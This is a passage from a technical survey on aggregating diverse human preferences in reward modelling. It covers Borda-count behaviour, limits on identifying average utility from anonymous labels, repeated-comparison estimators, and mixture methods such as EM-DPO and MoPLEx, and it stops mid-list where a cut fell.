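To see how often this might matter with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards by political group for the answer options to 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 of the questions, about a fifth, changing how often each pair of options is compared could alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could alter the top option. In half of those 306 cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability away from an even spread was enough to change the ranking. A developer looking only at pooled labels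 would not know which rankings were stable.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit is not robust to adding near-copies of responses, and they propose a weighted version. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. A response and its near-copy then split roughly the weight that the original had alone. They tested this on one prompt, "Describe Paris", using GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and simulate three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest reward in the standard fit from romance to art, but barely changed the rewards in the weighted fit.

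The weights depend on how the developer measures distance between texts and on which texts count as possible, and neither choice has an obvious right answer. Procaccia and colleagues also designed the Paris data to show the problem and make no claim about how common it is. The weighted fit still ranks by a Borda count, but with a more even set of opponents, which makes the ranking more stable but no closer to average utility.

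### What one comparison per rater cannot determine

No loss function can recover average utility from anonymous labels in general. In the opening example, the first response wins 51.7% of the time but has an average lead of −0.5. A population in which every rater has a lead of 0.07 produces the same win rate. If each rater labels one comparison, the two populations produce the same distribution of data, so even the sign of the average lead is not identifiable. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a similar impossibility result for raters who choose without noise. Procaccia and colleagues proved one for Bradley–Terry raters, showing that the estimate can be arbitrarily far from the true average even with only two raters and two responses. Shirali and colleagues extended that result to any continuous model of choice.

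*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) quantifies how much utility can be lost by fitting a single reward model to raters who disagree. It puts each rater's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumes that a rater prefers y to y′ with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y′))), so a higher β means more decisive raters. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations.

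The construction singles out one response, *a*, among many. A minority of raters has utility 1 for *a* and 0 for every other response. The majority has utility 0 for *a* and a small utility ε for every other response. The minority is just large enough that *a* wins exactly half of its comparisons. The other responses tie with each other, so every win rate in the data is 50%.

For instance, let β = 4.6, at which a rater picks the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time, and let ε = 0.1. The minority then makes up 18.7% of raters. The average utility of a is 0.187, while every other response has 0.081. With one label per rater, the data are a series of fair coin flips whichever response happens to be a, so no method can find it more often than by guessing. As ε shrinks and the number of responses grows, the loss approaches a factor of

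(β / 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.34 for β = 4.6 and roughly β/2 for large β. Since the construction already assumes unlimited labels and exact Bradley–Terry raters, it leaves two ways of doing better. One can assume something about how raters differ, or collect more than one label from each.

A few labels from each rater could reveal that a has passionate supporters, but they help maximise average utility only if the method sometimes picks a response that loses every head-to-head contest. Gölz and colleagues change the example slightly so that a majority prefers every other response to a. They show that the same lower bound then holds for any method that gives such a response no more than an even share of the probability. Most voting rules that people consider reasonable, including Borda count, have this property.

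### Assuming symmetric disagreement

Aouad and colleagues take the first approach and assume that individual utilities are spread symmetrically around their average. For any pair of responses, the difference in a rater's utilities is then as likely to be a given amount above the average difference as the same amount below it. A normal distribution of reward weights satisfies this assumption, and economists often use one to model varied tastes.

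If raters' deviations from the average utility difference are distributed symmetrically around zero, the majority's choice on a pair always agrees with average utility. To prove this, let ū be the first response's average lead in utility and ε a rater's deviation from it. The win rate is then g(ū), where g(t) = E[σ(t + ε)], and g is increasing because σ is. By symmetry, each rater with deviation ε has a counterpart with −ε, and σ(ε) + σ(−ε) = 1, so g(0) = ½. The win rate is therefore above one half exactly when ū is positive.

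The standard fit can still get the ranking wrong. Suppose half the raters have reward weights (2, −1) and half have (0, 1), so the weights are symmetric around their average, (1, 0). If the feature differences are independent standard normals, the first group has stronger preferences and therefore less influence on the pooled estimate. The estimate then points about 13 degrees away from the average and gives the second feature a positive weight, although its average weight is zero. This happens because the logistic loss fits the size of every win rate, but only whether a win rate is above or below 50% reliably indicates which response has the higher average reward.

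The sign estimator selects the reward function that scores the winner above the loser in as many comparisons as possible, ignoring the size of the score difference. For linear rewards, it recovers the direction of the raters' average weights, provided that feature differences vary continuously and include small differences in every direction. Under some further conditions, including that enough raters have weights close to the average, the angular error shrinks as n^(−1/3) in the number of labels n, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes about eight times as many labels, compared with four times at the usual n^(−1/2) rate. Methods that estimate the full distribution of reward weights without assuming such structure are much slower, with rates like n^(−1/d), where d is the number of features, because language-model features number in the thousands.

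Maximising the number of correctly ordered pairs is also hard, because the count jumps whenever a pair changes order and stays flat in between. Aouad and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth curve that they make steeper as training proceeds. A convex loss would be easier to optimise, but it would bring back the biased estimate.

The test used 200 simulated personas, each built from one real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated each persona's probability of preferring one response to another on 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. These probabilities were used to compute each persona's reward weights, and so the true average was known. The standard fit was 63 degrees away from that average and ordered 12% of the pairs differently. The sign estimator reduced the angle to 41 degrees and the disagreement to 8%, even though the personas were not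 constructed to be symmetric. Its advantage grew when the personas' weights were spread further apart. At the widest setting, disagreement was 18% for the standard fit and 11% for the sign estimator.

These are useful gains for a change of loss function, but an error of 41 degrees is still large, and a single language model simulating 200 people may not reproduce the strong and lopsided disagreements that matter most. The symmetry assumption fails when a minority cares much more than the majority. In the 70/30 example, most choices favour the first response, so the sign estimator makes the same mistake as the standard fit. It would also do no better for the students who need to hear about Pell Grants. Anonymous labels on a single pair aren't enough to detect this failure, because a population in which everyone agrees, which satisfies the assumption, could produce the same win rate.

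The estimator also does not recover the size of reward gaps. With linear rewards this does little harm, because rescaling the weights has the same effect on policy training as changing the penalty τ. With more general rewards, the order of responses alone does not determine the trained policy unless τ is zero.

### Repeating the comparison with the same rater

The second way needs no assumption about how raters differ. If a rater judged the same pair many times, with independent noise each time, the share of wins p would reveal that rater's own gap, log(p / (1 − p)), and the developer could average the gaps across raters. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many repeats this takes. It compares language models instead of single responses. Each sampled case consists of one user, one task and one pair of models,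 and the user compares the pair d times. The target is the ranking of the models by average utility over users and tasks, and Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two models.

Estimating each user's gap by maximum likelihood and then averaging the estimates works badly. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the method caps every estimated gap at 1. If a user's true gap is 1, the estimate can therefore be too low but never too high. This produces a bias of order 1/√d, where d is the number of repeats, and adding users does not remove it. Getting the bias below Δ requires on the order of 1/Δ² repeats.

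The better estimator uses harmonic numbers, H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, with H₀ = 0. If the first model wins W of the d comparisons, the estimated gap is

(1/β) · (H_W − H_(d−W)).

For β = 1 and d = 4, three wins give 0.83 where the log odds would give 1.10, and four wins give 2.08 where the log odds would be infinite. The expected value of the estimate is

(1/β) · Σ from k = 1 to d of [p^k − (1 − p)^k] / k,

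and continuing this sum for ever gives exactly (1/β) log(p / (1 − p)), the true gap. The bias is just the part of the series beyond d, which shrinks exponentially, so a number of repeats proportional to log(1/Δ) is enough.

With one label per rater, the expected estimate is 2p − 1, which carries the same information as the win rate. In the 70/30 example, its average over raters is +0.03, while the true value is −0.5, so the sign is wrong. The average stays positive for two, three and four repeats, then turns negative at five (−0.003) and approaches the true value as repeats increase, reaching −0.27 at twenty.

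Aiyer and Shao also prove that no method can do better than log(1/Δ) in general. For a user with win probability p, the probability of any sequence of d labels is a polynomial in p of degree at most d. Two populations with the same first d moments of p (the averages of p, p², ..., p^d) therefore produce identical data. Their average gaps can still have opposite signs, because the log odds are not a polynomial in p. The largest such gaps shrink exponentially with d, so the required d grows as log(1/Δ).

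Drawing the number of repeats at random for each user and task lowers the average number needed. The quantity p^k is the chance that the first model wins all of the first k comparisons, so the labels give a direct estimate of each term of the series. The number drawn is usually small, so the method gives the rarely reached later terms more weight to compensate. It still occasionally needs log(1/Δ) repeats, but the average stays bounded however small Δ is.

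The logarithmic expression omits a constant that depends heavily on how decisive raters are. Aiyer and Shao bound the bias with a formula and choose d to bring the bound below Δ/8. For Δ = 0.05, this takes d = 14 repeats if β = 1, where raters pick the best possible option over the worst only 73% of the time. At β = 4.6 it takes about 310, because large reward gaps are hard to estimate from win rates. These numbers of repeats are sufficient, but a given population may need fewer.

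The experiments used simulated labels. One sorted the prompts of a public Chatbot Arena dataset into 30 clusters, fitted separate scores for the language models in each, and treated those scores as true utilities for five models with Δ = 0.005. It then shifted gradually from the real mix of prompts to one designed to make naive averaging fail, keeping every model's average utility fixed. The number of repeats that naive averaging needed rose sharply, but it hardly changed for the other methods, including the harmonic and randomised ones. In a synthetic experiment with Δ between 0.06 and 0.002, the randomised method averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per user and task.

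No person in these experiments answered the same question five times. People remember their answers and try to be consistent, so repeated labels on the same two texts are unlikely to be independent, and a rater who repeats their first answer will appear to have an overwhelming preference. Existing data also has too few repeated labels per person for this method. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user, mostly on different prompts. A platform that compares models could show new responses from the same two models each time. This would reduce the effect of memory, but the result would also reflect variation between responses.

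If a developer knows the rater types, one rater of each type can replace repeats. Shirali and colleagues have one rater of every type label each comparison and keep only the unanimous ones. Among those, the odds that the first response won are the product of the odds for each type, so their logarithm is the sum of the types' gaps. Suppose experts favour a technical medical response by 4 points and lay raters disfavour it by 2. An expert and a lay rater both choose it 11.7% of the time and both reject it 1.6% of the time, a ratio of about 7.4. The logarithm of that ratio is 2, which is twice the average gap of 1. The pair disagrees the other 87% of the time, and the method discards those labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss function that trains a policy directly on such labels and converges to the best policy has to discard every comparison with disagreement.

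They also propose a less demanding correction that uses two labels from the same rater to estimate the variance in the approximation above. It reduces the bias but does not remove it.

### Whether average utility is the right target

Average utility is hard to estimate, which would matter less if another target were just as good. A classic argument for the average is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If individuals and society both rank risky prospects according to the standard axioms of expected utility, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then society must rank prospects by the sum of individual utilities. Aouad and colleagues rely on this theorem but acknowledge that their utilities describe choices between definite responses, not risky prospects.

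Shirali and colleagues start from the fact that preference comparisons determine each rater type's rewards only up to an added constant. An aggregate is therefore well defined only if its ranking of responses stays the same when those constants change. They show that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement. Maximising the reward of the worst-off type fails, for example, because adding a constant to one type's rewards can change which type is worst off. If the weights must also be equal, the aggregate must be the average.

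The average still assumes that utility has the same unit for everyone, an assumption we can't test using the labels. In the Bradley–Terry model, the unit comes from how consistently a rater chooses. The model predicts that a rater with a utility gap of 4 between two options will pick the preferred one 98% of the time, compared with 73% for a rater with a gap of 1. The first rater may care more, or may just be more attentive, more expert or more stubborn. Treating the fitted gaps as intensities therefore gives more influence to people who answer predictably. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so it is sometimes an advantage that Borda count discounts them.

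Win rates avoid the problem of units because each rater's choice counts once, and anonymous labels identify them. They also limit how bad the outcome can be for average utility. Let U(y) be the average utility of y. Gölz and colleagues show that

P(y beats y′) − ½ ≤ β · [U(y) / 4 − ℓ · U(y′)], where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½) / β.

If y wins at least half of its comparisons with the best response y′, the left side is at least zero, so U(y) is at least 4ℓ times U(y′). For β = 4.6, y therefore has at least 43% of the best average utility. This is a distortion of at most 2.34, which matches the lower bound for anonymous labels.

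Sometimes no single response wins at least half the time against every other, but there is always a random mixture of responses that does. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any other policy equally close to the starting model. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the best possible guarantee however the developer samples pairs of responses, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing.

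The guarantees for the standard reward model are weaker. Without a limit on how far the policy may move, its distortion is at least about β for decisive raters and at most the square of the optimal bound. This upper bound is 5.5 for β = 4.6. With a limit on the policy, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. In the example behind this result, most comparisons involve a response the policy can hardly ever write. The reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of the rare one between the two responses the policy can choose from, and ranks those two in the wrong order. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues consider this a concern for Chatbot Arena, which deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

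A third option is to follow majorities. A response that a majority prefers to each alternative is a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count may fail to select it. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that this failure is rare in practice because most datasets have only one label per comparison. Every recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, and a response that beats all others in the data gets the highest reward. That response may not be the population's Condorcet winner, though, because each label records one rater's choice and the majority may disagree. They also make a more useful proposal for data with several labels per pair, which is to replace the labels with the majority's choice before fitting. If every pair appears equally often, the fit then ranks responses by how many others they beat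 (the Copeland rule), so a Condorcet winner always comes first.

In the summary example, the medium summary is the Condorcet winner, so majority voting and Borda count both pick it, and two of the three types get a summary they care little for. Whether that is a fair compromise or a waste depends on what the developer owes people with strong preferences. Shirali and colleagues call this a social and policy question, and they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight than an equal average would. But for a developer who has only anonymous labels and no reason to assume symmetry, win rates are the defensible choice, because the developer can't estimate average utility from those labels.

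## Recovering groups of raters from anonymous labels

To give experts and lay people different responses, a platform has to know which reward functions its raters have and how common each one is. A win rate or an average utility does not provide this information. Anonymous labels on pairs of responses generally do not determine it either, but choices among three or more responses can, under assumptions about the raters and the data.

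The usual starting point is the linear reward, with weights that now differ between raters. A rater with weights β gives response y the reward β·φ(x, y), and f is the distribution of β over the population. If each rater picks one response from y₁, …, yₙ, the share who pick y₁ is

P(y₁ chosen) = E[exp(β·φ(x, y₁)) / Σᵢ exp(β·φ(x, yᵢ))],

where the average is over f. Economists call this the random coefficients logit model.

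### Opposed raters cancel out in pairs

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove with a short counterexample that pairs do not identify f. Let half the raters have weights β and the other half −β, and let z be the feature difference between two responses. The win rate is

½σ(β·z) + ½σ(−β·z) = ½σ(β·z) + ½[1 − σ(β·z)] = ½,

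because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). Every pair splits 50–50 whatever β is, including β = 0, where nobody has any preference at all. The ambiguity of an even split on a single medical question therefore remains however many different pairs the raters label.

The problem also arises in populations that split unevenly. In any population where some raters have weights β and some have −β, moving 1% of all raters from β to 2β and another 1% from −β to −2β leaves every win rate unchanged, because the two changes cancel in every pair. However, the population now contains more people with strong views.

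*Position*, a paper on aligning models with several groups at once, simulates fitting one Bradley–Terry model to such data. The two simulated groups had opposing preferences over five attributes. The fitted weights were close to zero, and the mean squared error was 0.008 for the pooled preferences but 0.06 to 0.07 within each group. A developer who checked only the pooled error would have missed the larger errors within each group.

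### What a third response adds

Suppose the platform also has a mixed response, whose features are halfway between those of the technical and plain responses, and asks each rater to pick the best of the three. The table gives the choices of three populations that pairwise data cannot distinguish.

| Lead of technical over plain | Any pair | Technical chosen | Mixed chosen | Plain chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
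| 0 for everyone | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| +2 for half, −2 for half | 50% | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| +4 for half, −4 for half | 50% | 44% | 12% | 44% |

In the logit model, a third option does not change the odds with which one rater chooses between the other two. If all raters were alike, three responses that tie in pairwise comparisons would therefore each get a third of the choices. A mixture of raters breaks this rule, because someone who passes over both the mixed and the plain response reveals two preferences that are known to belong to the same person. This inference depends on each rater following the logit model. If individual raters avoid middle options whenever they see three, the analysis will wrongly indicate two opposed groups.

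The general result comes from Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, and Chidambaram and colleagues apply it to raters. With at least three responses to choose from and one choice per rater, f is identifiable under conditions on its moments, on the features and on who sees what. A special case makes the conditions easier to understand. Let two of the three responses have identical features, and let the remaining one differ from them by z. A rater picks that one with probability σ(β·z − log 2). For small z, the share of raters who do so is

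1/3 + (2/9)·E[β·z] + (1/27)·E[(β·z)²] − (1/81)·E[(β·z)³] + …,

while the win rate in a pair is

1/2 + (1/4)·E[β·z] − (1/48)·E[(β·z)³] + ….

Pairs lack the even powers, which measure how widely raters are spread. With three responses, every power is present, so varying z reveals every moment of β.

The moments must then determine the distribution. Fox and colleagues' theorem ensures this with the Carleman condition, which requires that all moments exist and that

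Σ m_l^(−1/l) = ∞, where m_l = E[‖β‖^l].

This condition limits how fast the moments can grow. It holds for any finite number of rater types and for normal, uniform and exponential distributions. A log-normal distribution fails it because its l-th moment grows roughly like e^(l²/2).

The features must vary over an open set around zero. The moments come from how the choice shares behave near z = 0, so the data must include responses that differ slightly from each other in every direction. Variation near zero is enough, whereas related proofs used features that range over very large values. Chidambaram and colleagues interpret the condition as requiring prompts and responses that vary along several dimensions, such as helpfulness, harmfulness and coherence. Real texts form a discrete set, so they can satisfy the condition only approximately. Three-way choices also cannot separate features that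 always rise together, as jargon and length did in the earlier example.

Finally, β must be independent of the features, so that raters of every type see the same mix of prompts and responses. Random assignment achieves this, but independence fails when raters write their own prompts.

Even when all the conditions hold, estimating f is hard. If half the raters have β·z = 1 and half have −1, they choose the odd response out 36.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for indifferent raters. It takes about 850 labels on this one triple for that gap to equal two standard errors, and estimating higher moments takes far more. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) proves that the distribution function and quantiles of β are only irregularly identified under Fox and colleagues' conditions. Unlimited data would therefore reveal, for example, what share of raters puts a negative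 weight on jargon, but estimates of that share improve more slowly than the usual n^(−1/2) rate.

### Correlated rewards

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) finds the same divide between pairs and triples in the correlated probit model, which uses no features and gives each of n responses its own reward. A randomly drawn rater's rewards follow a joint normal distribution with means μᵢ and covariances Sᵢⱼ, and the rater picks the response with the highest reward. A positive covariance between two responses means that raters who like one tend to like the other, so a rater's past choices help to predict later ones.

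In a pair, response i beats j with probability

Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(Sᵢᵢ + Sⱼⱼ − 2Sᵢⱼ)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If all means are equal, every pair splits evenly whatever the covariances are. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for three or more responses and any means and covariances, infinitely many other combinations give the same pairwise win rates.

Best-of-three choices can distinguish cases that pairwise choices cannot. If the rewards of three responses are independent, with equal means and variances, each response is the favourite of a third of raters. If two of the responses are instead near-copies that each rater values almost equally, the third gets half the choices and the copies get a quarter each, although every pair still splits evenly.

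The proof combines best-of-three choices with pairwise win rates. Together they give the probability of each full order, since

P(i first, j second, k third) = P(j beats k) − P(j is the best of the three).

Each pairwise win rate gives the mean gap between two responses in units of that gap's standard deviation. The probabilities of the full orders then give the correlation between two gaps. Because the gap between i and k is the sum of the gaps between i and j and between j and k, these correlations also determine the relative sizes of the standard deviations. Putting triples that share a pair on a common scale extends the result to any number of responses. For three responses, the model has four free parameters, but best-of-three choices supply only two independent numbers and pairs supply three, so neither is enough alone.

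To estimate every mean and covariance to within ε, their method needs a number of labels that grows like n²/ε², and they show that this growth rate is close to optimal. The bound is useless for planning a dataset because it contains the factor γ^(−24), where γ is the probability of the rarest order of any triple. Since γ is at most 1/6, this factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. Growth with n² would also require too many labels for a language model, where n counts every response to every prompt, unless the rewards depend on shared features.

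In the experiments, a model used a person's ranking of four items to predict which of two others that person would prefer. On simulated data with equal means and strong correlations, the probit model was right 50% of the time when fitted to pairs and 79% when fitted to three-way choices. The model fitted to pairs also estimated correlations that did not exist, and its estimates changed with the starting values, as expected if the data do not determine them.

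On real preferences for sushi, jokes and films, the gain was much smaller. Across 16 combinations of dataset and features, the probit model did 1 to 5 percentage points better with three-way choices than with pairs, but an ordinary logit model with no correlations did as well in 14 of the 16. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute this to strong average preferences. When most people like the same films, knowing who likes what adds little to accuracy. The correlations matter more when choosing a set of items. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the logit model picked two cuts of tuna, while the correlated model picked tuna and sea urchin, which divides opinion. More people found their favourite on the second menu.

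### Mixtures of a few rater types

So far the distribution of rewards could be spread over a continuum. A developer may instead assume that there are only k rater types, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores for a fixed set of items. Type h makes up a share α_h of raters, and the win rate is

P(i beats j) = Σ_h α_h · σ(u_hi − u_hj),

where u_hi is the score that type h gives to item i. For rankings, the corresponding model is the Plackett–Luce model, in which a rater picks the best item with logit probabilities, then the best of those that remain, and so on down the list.

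Fang and colleagues explain that "identifiable" has two meanings for these mixtures. Strict identifiability requires that every possible set of scores and shares be uniquely determined, apart from the order of the types. Generic identifiability allows exceptions of measure zero, which means that scores and shares drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being an exception.

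| Each rater supplies | Two types | More types |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | Not strictly; generically from 5 items | Not strictly; generic case largely open |
| The best of three | Not strictly; generically from 4 items | Not strictly; generic case largely open |
| A full ranking of m items | Strictly from 4 items | Not strictly if k ≥ (m + 1)/2; generically up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! types if m ≥ 6 |

The results for full rankings come from *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016). With ten items, strict identifiability fails for six or more types, but generic identifiability holds for up to 24 types. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) shows that strict identifiability fails for two types when raters rank at most three items each. In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved the generic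 results for best-of-three choices and for pairs, where the question had been open. They wrote the win rates as a system of polynomial equations and used algebraic geometry to show that if the system has a unique solution at one suitable test point, it has one almost everywhere.

Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of equations makes the threshold of five items plausible. With two types of rater and n items, there are 2(n − 1) free scores and one free share, and each pair of items gives one equation. Five items therefore give nine unknowns and ten equations, while four items give seven unknowns and only six equations. This count does not prove the theorem, because having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution.

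The counterexample with β and −β is consistent with the generic theorem because it is one of the exceptions the theorem allows. It requires the second type's scores to be exactly the negatives of the first type's and the shares to be exactly equal, and such cases have zero volume in the parameter space. The theorem still offers limited reassurance, because populations near an exception can require very many labels. If the shares are 51% and 49%, the win rate is 0.49 + 0.02 · σ(β·z), which always lies between 49% and 51%. Telling a gap of 2 from a gap of 4 then means distinguishing 50.76% from 50.96%, which takes roughly 250,000 labels on that pair, even if the shares are known. The theorem also assumes exactly two types. When f can be any distribution, moving equal numbers of raters from β and −β to 2β and −2β leaves the distribution of labels unchanged, and this ambiguity affects far more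 than a few exceptional populations.

The table is consistent with the theorem that three-way choices identify any well-behaved f, because that theorem assumes linear rewards and continuously varying features, so the same weights determine a rater's rewards for infinitely many responses. The mixtures here allow each type any scores for a few fixed items. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two such mixtures that three-way comparisons cannot distinguish. In one population, half the raters rank four responses A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. In the other, half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D. Any three responses produce the same rankings in both populations. Only a ranking of all four shows whether the people who prefer A to B are also the ones who prefer C to D.

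Simulations in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) show a gap between theory and practice. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of Bradley–Terry models to repeated comparisons of every pair among 50 items, where the 1,225 win rates far outnumber the unknowns. The method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five. Such data are far richer than an ordinary preference dataset, where all information about types must come through shared features. The paper is mainly about language models' choices, but it also reports a fit to human choices from the Moral Machine experiment, a survey about whom a runaway car should spare. The effective number of components, which gives common types more weight than rare ones, was 2.6 for the human data. That figure depends partly on the prior, which favours a small number of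 components.

### EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues turn the mixture idea into a training method called EM-DPO. It combines expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard way to fit models with unobserved groups, with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO treats τ · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] as the reward, so a policy for each type also gives a reward function for that type. The developer chooses the number of types K and then alternates between two steps:

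1. Assign each rater softly to the types. For type k, multiply the type's current share by the probability that policy k gives to each of the rater's choices. Divide by the sum over all types. The result, γ_ik, is the probability that rater i belongs to type k.
2. Refit. The new share of type k is the average of γ_ik over raters. Policy k gets another round of DPO on everybody's labels, with each of rater i's labels weighted by γ_ik.

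Suppose there are two equally common types of rater, and a rater makes a choice that has probability 88% under the first type's policy and 12% under the second's. The rater then counts as 0.88 of a member of the first type and 0.12 of a member of the second. Three such choices by the same rater would raise the larger weight above 0.99, but with anonymous labels we have only one choice per rater.

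The assignment formula contains no term for the prompt because Chidambaram and colleagues assume that all types are equally likely to see each prompt, so its probability cancels. The method starts from an ordinary K-means clustering because identical initial policies would assign every rater equally to all types, and refitting would keep the policies identical. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that EM is sensitive to the starting point and may stop at a saddle point.

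One test of EM-DPO used a problem built to contain the counterexample. The responses were 990 phrases such as "act wild and crazy", each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits. Three synthetic personalities weighted the traits differently. Personalities 1 and 2 had opposite weights and each made up 30% of raters, while personality 3 made up the other 40%. Each simulated rater made one choice, from either two or three phrases. The table shows how often the best fitted policy for each personality picked the phrase that personality preferred.

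| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with known types | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
| K-means then DPO, three-way choices | 0.560 | 0.562 | 0.591 |
| K-means then DPO, pairs | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.584 |
| One policy for everyone | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.666 |

Three-way choices improved EM-DPO's accuracy for the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but not for the third. The gains are small, closing 28% of the gap to known types for personality 1 and 15% for personality 2. If each accuracy was measured on the 256 evaluation examples in the paper's settings, its standard error is about 3 points, so the 3.4-point gain for personality 2 could easily be chance. Part of EM-DPO's gain probably also comes from the extra information in picking the best of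 three rather than the better of two, since the K-means method, which has no model of rater types to identify, improved by about 1 to 2 points with three-way choices. For personality 3, a single policy for everyone did best among the methods that did not know the types.

A second test used survey answers from four countries, with 32 labelled pairs from each simulated rater. EM-DPO's accuracies were within 3 points of those obtained when the countries were known, but a single policy's accuracies were too, so the test provides little evidence about the grouping.

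A developer who knows the types still does not know which response to give an anonymous user. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore train one final policy to keep the largest regret of any type low, where a type's regret is the reward it loses compared with its own best policy. On the personality data, the largest regret was 3.44, compared with 4.14 for ordinary DPO and 6.26 for picking one of the policies at random. Regret is a sensible measure here because it compares rewards within a type, so the unknown constants cancel, but any mistakes in the types still affect it.

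### MoPLEx

Li and colleagues start from the result that a mixture of k Plackett–Luce models over rankings of m responses is not strictly identifiable when m ≤ 2k − 1. Distinguishing twelve types of rater would therefore require rankings of at least 24 responses. In their synthetic tests, pairwise comparisons separated three or four types no better than random guessing, while longer rankings recovered them.

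Few raters will rank 24 responses, so MoPLEx lengthens the rankings artificially. It uses a base language model to generate extra responses to each prompt and places them all, in no particular order, below the ones the rater ranked. It then fits the mixture by EM, as EM-DPO does, with the extra responses included among the losers. It scores a few responses exactly and estimates the scores of the others from gradients, which cuts time and memory by up to a factor of three.

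Li and colleagues prove that the mixture is identifiable if there are at least k extra responses and each type of rater gives them distinct scores. The proof assumes that the frequency of each possible ranking is known, including rankings that put the extra responses first. The lengthened data contain no such rankings, because no rater has seen the extra responses and the method always puts them last. Two populations that would rank the original responses identically therefore still produce identical data after the extra responses are added. The extra responses contribute only the assumption that they are worse. This assumption is mostly reasonable, since a separate ranking model scored 81% of them below the existing responses, but it adds no information about how raters differ.

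The results are nevertheless far better than those of earlier methods:

| | UltraFeedback, 4 types | Persona, 12 types |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings assigned to the right type, MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% |
| Rankings assigned to the right type, EM-DPO | 26.9% | 18.3% |
| Pairs ordered correctly, MoPLEx | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Pairs ordered correctly, EM-DPO | 59.3% | 49.6% |
| Pairs ordered correctly, ordinary DPO | 58.2% | 57.7% |

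In the UltraFeedback test, the "types" were four criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty, and Li and colleagues kept only prompts on which the criteria led to different rankings. Leaving out the generated responses lowered accuracy on pairs from 75.0% to 70.7%, which is still 11 points above EM-DPO, so most of the advantage must come from other parts of the method.

The Persona result, which comes from pairwise comparisons by twelve demographic profiles, needs a different explanation. If the profiles are equally common and all see the same comparisons, no method can assign more than 2 in 12 labels (17%) to the right profile on average, because a label has only two possible values and a method can name only one profile for each. EM-DPO and the other baselines are close to this ceiling, allowing for some luck in matching clusters to profiles. MoPLEx's accuracy of 57.1% is possible only if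 the comparisons differ between profiles, for example because the responses contain traces of the profile they were written for. MoPLEx may be good at finding such traces, but then the test does not show that it recovers groups from anonymous preferences, and the data violate the independence assumption of the identification theorem for three-way choices.

### Choosing the number of types

Fox and colleagues' theorem doesn't assume a particular number of types, but it assumes linear rewards. Chidambaram and colleagues leave the question open for other reward functions. The training methods work with any reward function that a network can represent, but the analyst has to supply the number of types. Li and colleagues set this number to the true values, 4 and 12. Chidambaram and colleagues tuned it on validation data with extensive labels from a few users in each group, which a developer with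 only anonymous labels would not have. This gave four types for the personality data, where the true number was three.

Real preferences probably vary continuously, as Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge, in which case there is no true number of groups to find. A mixture of three groups and a mixture of six may predict the labels about equally well but differ in which groups they contain and what those groups prefer. *Position* recommends that researchers report how their results change with the assumed mixture. For anonymous labels, this check is more useful than accuracy on held-out labels, because mixtures that the data cannot distinguish will be equally accurate.

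## Separating lasting disagreement from noise and unreliable raters

Before a platform looks for groups among its raters, it needs to know whether their disagreement lasts. It can't tell from anonymous labels whether an even split comes from raters with firm opposing preferences, raters who are torn between the answers, or raters with no preference. It can distinguish these cases by asking some raters the same question twice and letting raters decline to choose, provided that the repeated answers are independent.

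### Repeated labels and abstentions

Saravanan and colleagues describe a comparison without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. Let mᵢ be the lean of rater i, which is the probability that this rater prefers the first response minus the probability that they prefer the second. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for a rater with no tendency either way. Three quantities summarise the population:

- the average lean m̄;
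- the lasting disagreement V, which is the variance of mᵢ across raters;
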